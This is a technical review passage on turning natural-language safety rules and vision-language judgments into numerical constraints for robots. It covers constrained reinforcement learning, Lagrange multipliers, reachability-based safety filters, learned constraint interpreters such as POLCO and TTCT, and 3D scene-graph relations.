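# Turning language rules and vision-language judgments into safety constraints for robots

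## From a sentence to a number a robot can use

People state safety rules for robots in ordinary sentences, but the software that moves a robot works with numbers. A language-derived safety constraint is a limit on a robot's behaviour that has been converted from a sentence into a quantity a computer can check or penalise. Research on such constraints draws on control theory, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and large models that process text and images. Interest has grown as robots move into homes, hospitals and workplaces, where the people giving the rules are rarely engineers.

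Two rules of this kind are "keep liquids away from electronics" and "never touch the blade". The first underlies the leading example in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which a robot arm may not carry a cup of water above a laptop but may carry a dry sponge along the same path. The second comes from a hypothetical example in *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026), in which a user asks a robot to take a knife by the handle and never the blade.

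A distance sensor alone can check neither rule. When the robot holds a full cup 30 centimetres above a laptop, the sensor reads 30 centimetres, as it would for the sponge. The forbidden region is empty air, which is why Brunke and colleagues remark that semantically unsafe states are not necessarily "visible". The knife task requires contact, so the distance should reach zero, and the rule depends on which part of the knife the fingers touch. *RoboSeg* (2026), a system that labels the parts of objects for grasping, distinguishes a physically sound grasp from a grasp on the right part for the task. When the task is to hand a kitchen knife to a person, the right part to hold is the blade, so even a four-word rule can conflict with a sensible request.

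### Policies, rewards and costs

A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that chooses a robot's next action from what the robot observes. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and returns text or a similarity score. Developers typically train it on internet-scale collections of captioned images (*VISOR*, 2026). A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a VLM. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name for systems that take camera images and an instruction and directly generate control commands, which excludes systems that only pick from a list of ready-made skills.

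Adding a safety rule to a VLA's instruction will probably do little, even though the VLA accepts sentences. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) explain in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that a VLA usually learns by copying demonstrations and may ignore a safety prompt unlike anything in them. Most researchers therefore express the rule numerically, outside the instruction.

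In reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward after each step, a number that measures progress on the task. A cost is a separate number, positive when the robot breaks a safety rule and zero otherwise. Keeping the two separate avoids having to make the reward strongly negative whenever, for example, water passes over a laptop. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that large negative rewards can destabilise training and produce an agent that will not move. With a single number, the designer would also have to decide in advance how many delivered cups are worth one ruined laptop. With a separate cost, the designer instead sets a budget, the highest expected total cost allowed for the policy.

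The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts this into mathematics. Write π for a policy, r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, and γ for a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Then J_R(π) is the expected sum of γ^t r_t over an episode, J_C(π) is the expected sum of γ^t c_t, and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Where the rule comes as text, Yang and colleagues let both the cost function and the budget depend on the wording. One sentence in their collection allows the agent to walk on lava up to five times, and there the text itself supplies d. Neither of the two household rules names a figure, though "never" suggests zero.

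### The multiplier

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to fold the constraint into the objective with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

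λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)),

with η a small step size. The price rises while cost exceeds the budget and falls while it does not.

Suppose a robot delivers cups of water, and the cost is 1 for every time step that a cup spends above a laptop. The budget is 2 such steps per delivery. The current policy takes a shortcut that keeps the cup above the laptop for 7 steps, λ is 0.5, and η is 0.1. Ignoring the discount, the update gives 0.5 + 0.1 × (7 − 2) = 1.0. If the shortcut earns 5 more units of reward than the detour, its net advantage falls from 5 − 0.5 × 7 = 1.5 before the update to 5 − 1.0 × 7 = −2 after it, so training now favours the detour.

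It may not stay there. On the detour the cost is 0, which is under budget, so each further update lowers λ by 0.2. At 0.8 the detour still scores higher, but at 0.6 the shortcut does again. A real policy changes more gradually, but it has the same tendency. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace this to the update rule, which accumulates past violations and so reacts late. Costs overshoot the budget and then oscillate around it.

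In the example, the best policy within the budget takes the shortcut on two deliveries in every seven, for an average cost of exactly 2. (Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy in a CMDP may have to randomise.) A constraint on expected cost therefore allows a limited rate of violations, which is hardly what someone means by "never". Setting the budget d to zero comes closer, but average cost cannot fall below zero, so λ can then only rise or stay the same. If the cost comes from an imperfect reading of the scene, any false alarm that the robot cannot avoid will push λ up for as long as training lasts.

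### Margins and the worst case

A cost of zero gives no hint of how close the robot came to a violation. In common driving benchmarks, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, point out, the collision cost becomes nonzero only at the collision, and a car heading for a barrier gets no direct indication of the hazard. A safety margin h keeps that information. It is a signed number, positive in safe states and negative in states that break the rule. The cost follows from it as

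c = max(−h, 0),

the form that Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use for VLAs. Let h be the sideways distance from cup to laptop minus a buffer of 10 centimetres (a crude stand-in for the true shape of the forbidden region). At 25 centimetres the margin is 15 and the cost 0. At 4 centimetres the margin is −6 and the cost 6.

Many rules do not reduce naturally to a fixed distance, as Tabbara and colleagues observe of toppling a stack or spilling a drink. One alternative is to use a VLM as a judge, asking it whether the current image shows a failure and mapping "yes" to a negative constant and "no" to a positive one. The sign of this margin shows whether the VLM sees a failure, but its size is meaningless, so the margin again does not show how close the robot is to the boundary.

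Even an exact margin describes only the present, and an action that breaks no constraint now can make a later failure unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that yanks an open bag of sweets up by the bottom. For an instant nothing has spilled, but the robot can no longer prevent the spill.

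The worst-case value deals with it by looking ahead:

V(s) = max over policies of min over times t ≥ 0 of h(s_t), starting from state s.

V is the lowest margin the robot will pass through from here on if it ignores its task and acts only to keep that minimum as high as possible. If V is negative, the robot will break the rule whatever it does. Suppose an arm is swinging a cup towards the laptop with a margin of 3 centimetres. Braking hard would give margins of 3, 0 and −2 before the arm stops, while swerving would give 3, 1 and −1. If those are the only options, V is −1, although h is still 3. J_C adds up costs and averages them over episodes, so good runs can offset bad ones, whereas V depends only on the lowest margin.

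Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory that defines V, computes it recursively because trying every future is infeasible. The value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the best value the robot can reach with one action. When the state is a camera image, researchers train a neural network to approximate V.

### Safety filters

A safety filter is a runtime component that replaces a policy's proposed action when that action would lead to a violation. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the robot safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the check fails. The worst-case value V supplies both the monitor and the fallback. While V stays positive, the filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged, and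 at the boundary it switches to the action that best preserves V.

In principle, switching interferes as little as possible, but it can make the robot jitter if the policy keeps pushing towards the boundary. Other filters solve a small optimisation problem at every control cycle to find the allowed action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother motion. When a network has learned the value, a filter usually requires it to be slightly above zero to allow for the network's errors.

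The guarantee holds only if, as Wang and colleagues require, the robot starts inside the set of states that the fallback can keep safe and the filter rejects every action that fails the check. The mathematics does not test whether h expresses what the person meant. Nakamura and colleagues write of their own filter that a robot can promise only to try its hardest to avoid failure in its representation of the world.

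### Four stages, and an error at each

Every method must interpret the sentence, ground its words in the scene, assign a number (h or c), and use that number in training or at runtime. Some systems use a separate module for each stage, and others combine several stages in one network. The navigation system in *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) keeps the stages separate, which makes it a convenient example.

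The first step is to interpret the rule. In Feng and colleagues' system, a language model fills in a form with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. For the liquids rule, it has to recognise that a cup of water counts as a liquid, that a laptop counts as electronics, and that "away from" includes the space overhead. A typical error is to keep the nouns but lose the relation, which turns the rule into "the cup must not touch the laptop". A worse error is to reverse a prohibition. Kim and colleagues suspect that grasping models read "do not touch" a part as an order to grasp it, because every part name in their training data marked a place to hold. A robot with many rules must also work out which ones apply to its current task, which *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) identifies as a particular difficulty.

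Grounding links the words to particular objects, regions and quantities around the robot. In *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026), a language model names each relevant thing in several phrasings, from a bare noun to a fuller description, a segmentation model outlines it in every camera view, and the system fits a box around the resulting 3D points. A knife has to be labelled by part, so every point on its surface gets a label such as "handle" or "blade". With the liquids rule, the typical failure is that the vision model labels a closed laptop as a book, so the system doesn't apply the rule to it, even though the rule itself is sound.

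The next step is to produce the number, which may be a distance minus a buffer, the output of a short program, or a judge's score. A plausible number can still be wrong. A 10-centimetre buffer may suit a cup that is moving slowly but be far too small for one that is moving fast, because the water travels further when it spills. A judge's score can also be wrong, and it is harder to inspect.

In the last stage, a filter uses the number to control the robot, and this can go wrong even when h is right. If the filter detects a full cup of water nearing a laptop and stops the arm abruptly, the water can spill into the forbidden region even though the cup stays out of it. Feng and colleagues can rely on braking because a wheeled robot stops within a few steps and is then safe, but braking is not a reliable fallback for an arm carrying a full cup.

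Early mistakes tend to go unnoticed. If the map omits a laptop, the margin stays positive, the cost stays at zero, and training or filtering continues as if the robot were breaking no rules.

### Where the number comes from and when it acts

A measured cost is one that sensors or a simulator compute from physical quantities such as contact, force or distance. A semantic cost depends on what things are and what a rule means, and it comes from language or vision-language judgments. Sensor noise may make a measured cost inaccurate. Semantic judgments may identify hazards that no sensor registers, but they can also confuse objects, such as a laptop and a book, or indicate a hazard where there is none.

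Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, argue that physical and semantic safety lie on a spectrum, and that toward the semantic end, judgments depend more on context and harm comes longer after the violation. The two household rules support this view. Once software has located the blade, it can check the blade rule by measuring contact. The liquids rule combines a distance, which a camera can measure, with the judgment that the cup is full.

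Constraints also differ in when they act. SafeVLA, which fine-tunes VLAs as a CMDP, puts safety in the training objective and adds no filter at deployment, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). The finished policy then needs no judge or hazard map while it runs, but the rule is fixed once training ends and holds only on average. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this approach for treating safety as a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot acts, and proposes a separate constraint layer at runtime.

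A user can change a runtime constraint with a sentence. Feng and colleagues give the case of a nurse who tells a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed, a rule no one could have included in its training. But the whole system must then run while the robot moves. Their language model runs only when a new instruction arrives, perception runs at a fixed rate, and the filter runs at every control step. To run fast enough, the filter samples possible motions over a short horizon, so it loses the formal guarantee of permanent safety.

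The same mathematics can be used during training or at runtime. Tayal and Nambi estimate the worst-case value during training and use it to decide whether each policy update pursues reward or safety. They then deploy the policy without a filter.

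## Networks trained to read constraints written in ordinary language

Researchers built the first systems that accepted safety rules as text by training a network on example rules and behaviour that followed or broke them, then using the network's output as the cost. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024, and its language models are now obsolete. Like later methods, it also had the problem that a cost may arrive long after the mistake that caused it.

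In *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*, Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020) observed that reward functions take expertise to write and often need rewriting for each task, while people find it fairly easy to say what an agent should not do. They trained a constraint checker, a network that predicts whether the agent has broken a rule, and gave the agent negative reward for violations. The rules were written in structured language, meaning sentences with a fixed pattern. The agent learned to solve its tasks within the rules and could transfer these skills to other tasks.

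### HazardWorld and POLCO

Yang and colleagues kept the cost separate from the reward and let people phrase the rules freely. Their test environment, HazardWorld, is a 13-by-13 grid with tiles of lava, water and grass. An agent collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points respectively. It sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and receives one rule per episode.

The rules come in three types. A budgetary constraint limits how often the agent may touch something, such as water at most five times. A relational constraint sets a minimum distance from something, such as three squares from lava. "Keep liquids away from electronics" is also a relational constraint. A sequential constraint forbids the agent from touching one thing after it has touched another, such as water after grass. A kitchen robot that handles both raw chicken and salad would need a sequential constraint against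 touching the salad after the chicken.

Yang and colleagues collected the sentences by giving crowd workers the facts of a rule (for example, lava and five times) and asking them to explain the rule to a friend. An undergraduate then removed unusable answers, which left 984 sentences of about nine words each: 432 budgetary, 262 relational and 290 sequential. A second set of 2,381 sentences is for a simulated robot in Safety Gym, a collection of navigation tasks with continuous movement. Yang and colleagues trained on 80% of the sentences and tested on the other 20%.

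This split tests new wording more than new rules. With three hazards and budgets from 0 to 5, the 432 budgetary sentences can express only 18 different rules, an average of 24 sentences per rule, so nearly every test sentence will have paraphrases in the training set.

The method, POLCO, consists of a constraint interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter reads the sentence with an LSTM, a network that takes in words one at a time and keeps a running summary, and combines the summary with each cell of the agent's view. It outputs a mask, a 7-by-7 grid holding the probability that the rule forbids each cell, and a threshold, the limit that the sentence implies. For "touch water at most twice", a good mask marks every visible water tile and the threshold is 2. Sequential rules depend on where the agent has been, so another LSTM tracks this. If a rule forbids touching water after stepping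 on grass, the mask should mark water only once the agent has stepped on grass.

The policy network receives the view, the mask, the threshold, and a running comparison of the cost so far with the budget. During execution, the system estimates this cost from its own mask, adding one whenever the agent steps onto a marked tile, so an error in the mask also makes the count wrong.

Yang and colleagues first trained the interpreter on 5,000 episodes of random movement, for which they had computed the correct masks and thresholds. They then trained the policy on the simulator's true costs, with an algorithm that alternates between raising reward and moving the policy back towards the nearest one within the cost limit.

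On test sentences, the interpreter labelled 96% of cells correctly for budgetary rules, 92% for sequential rules and 81% for relational rules. A baseline that guesses the hazard from word statistics did almost as well on budgetary and sequential rules but scored only 65% on relational ones, presumably because a relational rule also forbids tiles within some distance of the hazard. At 81% accuracy, the interpreter mislabels about nine of the 49 visible cells.

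The table gives average reward and average violations per episode when the budget is zero. The three objects are worth 6 points in all.

| Agent | Budgetary: reward / violations | Relational: reward / violations | Sequential: reward / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 1.2 / 17.8 | 0.9 / 19.1 | 1.1 / 9.8 |
| POLCO's network, trained on reward alone | 5.7 / 8.0 | 5.1 / 17.3 | 5.8 / 2.5 |
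| POLCO's network, with a fixed penalty per violation | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 4.5 |
| POLCO | 5.0 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 1.0 |

Yang and colleagues report six to seven times the reward of the baselines, with 76% fewer violations on average. The reward ratios are this high largely because some baselines, such as the agent with a fixed penalty, collect almost no reward, though that agent's result does support their case against treating violations as negative reward. Compared with the same network trained on reward alone, POLCO gives up some reward on budgetary rules and cuts violations from 8.0 to 1.9 per episode, which is a real improvement but still above the zero that the rule allowed.

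The perfect score on relational rules is less impressive than it looks, because POLCO collected barely more reward than an agent moving at random. Tetteh and Fleming warn of the same problem in a racing simulator, where lower cost largely reflected less distance travelled.

The budgetary results also help show whether the number in the sentence matters. Adding each budget back to the reported excess gives the actual number of touches per episode, which was 1.9 under a budget of zero, 2.3 under a budget of two and 2.9 under a budget of four. So the agent touched the hazard only once more per episode when the rule allowed four touches than when it allowed none. It had little need of the extra touches, since its reward was about 5 in every case, but it clearly did not obey the rule that allowed none.

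Misreading the sentence explains only a small part of this. When Yang and colleagues replaced the interpreter's output with the correct mask and threshold, the agent still averaged 1.5 violations under a zero budget. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the agent's difficulty learning to act on the rule. On a map containing only lava, which the agent had not trained on, violations rose to 2.9 per episode under the same budget.

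### Language models that already know the words

The HazardWorld grid sentences contain 526 different words, and an interpreter trained from scratch on them can learn only those. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces that interpreter with two models already trained on large collections of text. A decoder, a text-generating model (here GPT-3.5), condenses the rule to what it forbids. An encoder, a smaller model of the BERT family, then turns the condensed rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

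A hand-written program also describes the agent's current situation in a sentence made from a template, and the encoder embeds that too. The predicted cost is

ĉ = 1 if cos(h_rule, h_scene) > T, and 0 otherwise.

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which approaches 1 as their directions align. T is a threshold, which Lou and colleagues set to 0.4 in the grid and 0.55 in a robot navigation task. A rambling warning about molten rock might become "do not touch lava", whose embedding should be close to that of "the agent is standing on lava".

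To improve the comparison, Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on pairs of rules, training it to give a similarity near 1 when both rules forbade the same thing and near 0 otherwise. The system then caught 98.0% of true violations, up from 86.6%, and about 90% of its alarms were correct. On a map filled with lava except for one winding path, agents averaged 3.2 violations per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 without it.

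Pretraining helped the method predict costs. When Lou and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with an LSTM, the policy still learned well if the simulator supplied true costs, but the LSTM could not predict costs, and training on its predictions collapsed. The policy only needed to tell the rules apart, whereas predicting a cost requires relating a rule to a description of the scene. Lou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether each described situation broke the rule. Both did worse than the embedding method, though GPT-4 came closer. Models of that generation are a poor guide to current ones.

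In several tasks, agents trained on predicted costs broke fewer rules than agents trained on true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be responsible. If the predictor treats a risky but permitted action as a violation, such as walking along a cliff edge, the policy learns to keep further away. They did not test this explanation separately.

The method works with a narrow kind of rule. Each environment came with 20 constraints, each requiring the agent to avoid one kind of hazard, so a rule and a scene description that mentioned the same hazard usually meant a violation. The method also evaluates only a single moment, so it cannot count touches or track their order. And it depends on the template to report the relevant facts. For the liquids rule, a description of a cup above a laptop omits the most important fact if it leaves out whether the cup is full.

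### Comparing a rule with a whole trajectory

Checking whether an agent has broken the rule "Don't touch lava after grass" requires knowing what it touched earlier. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built TTCT, a system that compares the sentence with the agent's entire history. They wrote more than 200 constraints covering counts, sequences and distances, as well as small arithmetic problems in which the agent has 20 health points and loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass.

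A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. TTCT uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to produce an embedding H_t of everything up to step t, and BERT to produce an embedding L of the rule. Training is contrastive, so the networks learn from matching and non-matching pairs, where a trajectory matches a rule if it breaks that rule. Training increases the similarity between L and the trajectory's final embedding for matching pairs and reduces it for non-matching pairs. The training target allows one trajectory to match several rules, since a path that breaks a rule against crossing grass and then lava also breaks "don't touch lava".

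In the five-step trajectory floor, lava, grass, floor, lava, the lava at step 2 is allowed because the agent has not yet touched grass. Touching grass at step 3 makes lava forbidden, so the agent breaks the rule at step 5. A network trained only on complete trajectories might treat any lava as a violation and flag step 2.

The within-trajectory loss is there to prevent this. It turns the similarities between the rule and H_1 to H_T into shares p_1 to p_T that add up to 1, where T is the step at which the violation occurs, and then penalises any share that falls on an earlier step:

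loss = −(1/T) × [sum over t < T of log(1 − p_t) + log p_T].

If the shares are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.60, the loss is about 0.19. If the network confuses the two lava steps and gives shares of 0.05, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.40, the loss is about 0.33. The tile is the same in both steps, so the network can lower the loss only by using the earlier steps.

In tests, Dong and colleagues found that TTCT caught 98% of violations, but about one alarm in five was false.

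### Spreading one cost over many steps

Detecting the violation at step 5 does not show the agent that stepping on grass made lava dangerous. In Dong and colleagues' environments, the hand-written cost is 0 until the agent breaks the rule, when it becomes 1 and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning can in principle trace that cost back to the grass, but may need a great many episodes.

TTCT therefore spreads a cost over the steps before the violation. One small network predicts a total Ĉ, between 0 and 1, from the text of the rule. Another predicts a cost ĉ_t for each step from the rule and from H_t, after weighting H_t by its similarity to the rule. Training reduces the squared difference between the two:

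(ĉ_1 + … + ĉ_(T−1) − Ĉ)².

If Ĉ is 0.80, the first four steps of the example might receive costs of 0.02, 0.08, 0.45 and 0.25. At step 5 the similarity passes the alarm threshold and the cost becomes 1. The agent now receives a cost for the grass when it steps on it, and a smaller one for heading towards lava afterwards. TTCT assigned costs in roughly this way in a case that Dong and colleagues plotted, with lava and grass reversed. It gave larger costs to the lava steps that set up the violation and small, rising costs to floor steps as the agent approached the grass.

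However, minimizing the squared difference does not guarantee this result. Ĉ and the step costs are both predictions, and no label fixes either, so many ways of dividing the total would satisfy the equation equally well. Whether the network attributes the cost to the grass depends on what the embeddings already contain.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) learns how to divide blame for a violation among the steps of a run. It learns from whole or partial runs that someone has labeled acceptable or not, rather than from text. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of these factors is the predicted probability that no violation has happened so far. Training fits this product to the label. If five steps have factors of 1, 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.1, the probability is 0.09 and most of the blame falls on step 5. The policy must then keep its average predicted acceptability above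 a chosen level, which Low and colleagues set at 0.9.

TraCeS learned to satisfy the constraints reliably across 12 simulated control tasks without access to the cost function or the budget. Low and colleagues caution that its step values are useful substitutes for the hidden true costs but do not recover them. The target of 0.9 allows a violation in one run out of ten.

### How a learned cost can beat the true one

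Dong and colleagues trained agents with three constrained algorithms, once with the hand-written cost and once with TTCT's. They also tried a version of TTCT that doesn't spread the cost and returns only its yes-or-no alarm. PPO-Lagrangian uses the multiplier method. CPPO-PID is Stooke and colleagues' version of that method, which damps its oscillations. FOCOPS first finds the best constrained update, then fits the policy to it. The figures are the share of episodes in which the agent broke its rule.

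| Task and algorithm | Hand-written cost | TTCT | TTCT without spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 43% |
| Robot navigation, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% | 35% |
| Robot navigation, CPPO-PID | 35% | 11% | 29% |
| Robot navigation, FOCOPS | 41% | 10% | 23% |

TTCT did better than the hand-written cost in all six comparisons, by a factor of about four in the best case. The hand-written function defines what counts as a violation, so TTCT cannot have been more accurate. Its advantage must come from how its cost affects learning. Two possible explanations are earlier feedback and extra caution caused by false alarms.

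The last column helps to separate the effect of false alarms from that of early feedback, since TTCT without spreading keeps the false alarms but loses the early feedback. Without spreading, the violation rate for PPO-Lagrangian in the grid rises back to 56%, close to the 61% with the hand-written cost, so early feedback accounts for most of the reduction in violations. Reward was almost the same with the full TTCT as with the hand-written cost (2.70 against 2.71), so the agent did not become safer by doing less.

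With FOCOPS in the grid, the version without spreading had the fewest violations, but its reward was only 0.79, against 1.53 with the hand-written cost. That looks more like caution. In the other four rows, spreading always helped, while the version without it was sometimes better than the hand-written cost and sometimes worse. Early feedback is the better general explanation, though probably not the only one.

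The hand-written cost was also a weak baseline. In the navigation task, two of the three algorithms that used it broke rules more often than an agent trained with no constraint, which broke them in 32% of episodes. An engineer who knew the rule could have written a cost that also penalized stepping on grass, but Dong and colleagues did not test one. Their result shows that a dense learned cost can produce a better policy than a sparse correct one, but it is not evidence that a network understands a rule better than the person who programmed it.

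In absolute terms the rates remain high. Even with TTCT, agents broke their rule in between 10% and 48% of episodes.

### The supervision behind each method, and the distance to a robot arm

These methods reduce the work of writing costs by hand, but someone must still supply the missing knowledge. The constraint checker of Prakash and colleagues needed true costs for training, as Lou and colleagues point out. POLCO needed correct masks and thresholds, and then the simulator's costs as well. Lou and colleagues' method needed no true costs, but it needed the templates and information about which training rules forbade the same thing. TTCT needed no cost function while the policy trained, but its training pairs came from a program that examined random trajectories and described them with templates. A program that can match trajectories to the rules they break already contains much of what a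 hand-written cost would. TraCeS needs the least, a yes or no for each run, which a person can provide. In its main experiments the answers came from the simulator's hidden cost, and Low and colleagues added a small study with human feedback.

Grounding was also unusually easy. The HazardWorld grid has three hazards and four possible moves, and the simulator gives the agent the type of each tile it sees. The robot tasks add continuous movement, but the robot still only travels across a flat surface among a few labelled kinds of object. A robot arm that must never touch a knife's blade has to find the blade in a camera image and control where each finger lands. As future work, Yang and colleagues proposed marking the bounding box of each forbidden object in camera images. A box around a knife contains the handle as well as the blade, so the mask would forbid the grasp that the rule is meant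 to allow.

Collecting the data would also be harder. TTCT learned from trajectories that a random policy produced, many of which broke rules. Breaking rules does no harm in a grid world, but a real arm would have to cause damage, such as spilling water on a laptop, to produce similar examples. A vision-language model that judges camera images directly could replace the templates, but varied and realistic failures would still be needed.

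Recent work has brought text-conditioned safety to manipulation, at least in simulation. Tabbara and colleagues train a single safety filter that takes the constraint as text alongside the robot's observation, so it can enforce many rules. They still define failure by measured distances during training, so an engineer has to decide what each rule means in centimetres before the network can be trained on it.

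## Rules as relations between objects in a 3D scene

A rule can be written as a relation between named objects, such as above(cup, laptop). An engineer defines the relation in centimetres once, and the definition then applies to any cup and any laptop. To check the relation, the robot first needs a map of its surroundings that includes the objects' names and positions. If the result is wrong, someone can trace the error to a particular object or threshold, which is rarely possible with a learned embedding.

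### Building the map

A 3D scene graph is a map whose nodes are objects or places and whose edges are relations such as "on" or "above". In *3D Scene Graphs*, Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026) tie every node to the points it occupies in space and let nodes and edges have attributes, such as a material or the angle of an open door.

*ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) builds such graphs from RGB-D images, which record a colour and a distance for every pixel. A segmentation model outlines each region that looks like a separate object, without naming it. CLIP, a model that gives matching images and texts similar embeddings, turns each region into an embedding. The system then uses the distances and the camera's position to place each region's pixels in the room as a cloud of 3D points.

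A robot sees the same laptop from many angles, so the system has to work out which regions show the same object. It compares each new region i with every mapped object j that it partly overlaps:

similarity = (share of i's points within 2.5 cm of a point of j) + (1 + cos(f_i, f_j)) / 2,

where f_i and f_j are the embeddings. Each term lies between 0 and 1. The region joins the object with the highest score if that score exceeds 1.1, and otherwise starts a new node. If 70% of a region's points lie close to the mapped laptop and the cosine is 0.8, the score is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 and the two merge. A book leaning against the laptop might score 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.9 and get its own node. After a merge, the system pools the points and averages the embeddings.

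Gu and colleagues label a node by asking a VLM to describe the object in its ten best views and a language model to condense the descriptions. Brunke and colleagues build their map in much the same way, using 50 to 200 images per scene. However, they choose the closest label from a fixed list of object categories, so any object whose category is missing from the list is mislabeled.

To relate objects, Gu and colleagues measure how much the bounding boxes of each pair overlap, keep a tree of the strongest links, and have a language model name the relation on each link. A tree that connects 17 objects has 16 links out of 136 possible pairs, so the graph leaves out most relations. If a cup is in the air 30 centimetres above a laptop, its bounding box overlaps no other, so there is no basis for linking the two.

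Human raters judged 71% of the labels and 88% of the relations correct. The 88% covers only relations that are in the graph. Most of the wrong labels came from a now-obsolete captioning model, but the task is still hard. *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning* (2025) reports 74% for nodes and 67% for relations in graphs built from single views.

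### Turning "above" into a number

Computing a forbidden relation from the objects' positions whenever a rule needs it is safer than looking for a stored edge in a graph. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) allows only seven relations in its graph. Five of them (on, in, above, near and attached to) can be determined from geometry, but "part of" and "holding" cannot. A fixed list like this can express less than cost-function code that a language model writes freely, but an engineer can check every entry.

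That system defines "above" as vertically higher, even without contact. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, express the same idea as a signed number:

above(i, j) = (lowest point of i) − (highest point of j) − κ,

where κ is a minimum gap. The relation holds when the number is positive. By this definition, a cup on a high shelf across the kitchen is also above the laptop, so the liquids rule needs a second test, that the two objects overlap when seen from overhead. To combine tests with "and", Luo and colleagues take the smallest of their values.

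Suppose a closed laptop is 36 centimetres long, 24 wide and 2 thick, and a cup, treated as a square for simplicity, is 8 centimetres across. The robot holds the base of the cup 30 centimetres above the table, with the cup's centre 9 centimetres along and 6 across from the middle of the laptop. With κ at 1 centimetre, the height test gives 30 − 2 − 1 = 27. The overlap is 18 + 4 − 9 = 13 centimetres lengthways and 12 + 4 − 6 = 10 sideways. The smallest of the three values is 10, which is positive, so the cup counts as above the laptop and the safety margin is −10. The shortest move that brings the margin to zero is 10 centimetres sideways. If the robot instead moves the cup to 27 centimetres along and 0 across, the lengthways overlap becomes 22 − 27 = −5, so the cup no longer counts as above the laptop and the margin is 5.

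Luo and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, so that an optimiser can compute how a small movement of any object would change the result. The smooth minimum never exceeds the true one, so when a rule forbids a relation, the approximation makes the scene look slightly safer than it is. With three tests, the error can reach τ log 3, where τ controls the smoothing. If τ is 1 centimetre, that is about 1.1 centimetres.

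Some relations, such as pointing a knife at someone, have no convenient formula. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) learn these relations from images, while experts write the rules in logic. A small network estimates how likely each predicate in a rule is to be true. If it gives 0.9 to "the robot is holding scissors" and 0.8 to "the scissors are close to a person", their product, 0.72, measures how unsafe the scene is. Because every step is differentiable, the network can learn from labels that indicate only whether a scene satisfies the rule.

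On photographs of real robots, this system correctly classified every test scene about objects above a laptop, while Qwen3.5, a VLM with nine billion parameters, scored 78%. A plain classifier trained for that one task scored 98%, so the main advantages of the logic are its explanations and its predicates, which other rules can reuse, rather than its accuracy. A further test counted hard objects above the laptop as unsafe and soft ones as safe. Qwen3.5 got none of the hard objects right and 96% of the soft ones, which suggests that it labeled nearly everything safe. The logic-based system classified both kinds correctly, but only because someone had chosen hardness as the relevant property, and the same rule would forbid an empty cup and allow a dripping towel.

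### The semantic safety filter

Brunke and colleagues cover every step from building a map to moving the arm, and they use a language model, GPT-4o, to choose the constraints. For each object in the scene, the model identifies which of 12 spatial relations, such as above, under and around, would be unsafe for the object in the gripper. It also outputs whether the arm should be cautious near that object and whether the gripper may rotate freely. For a cup of water in the gripper and a laptop in the scene, it outputs (laptop, above), (laptop, caution) and constrained rotation.

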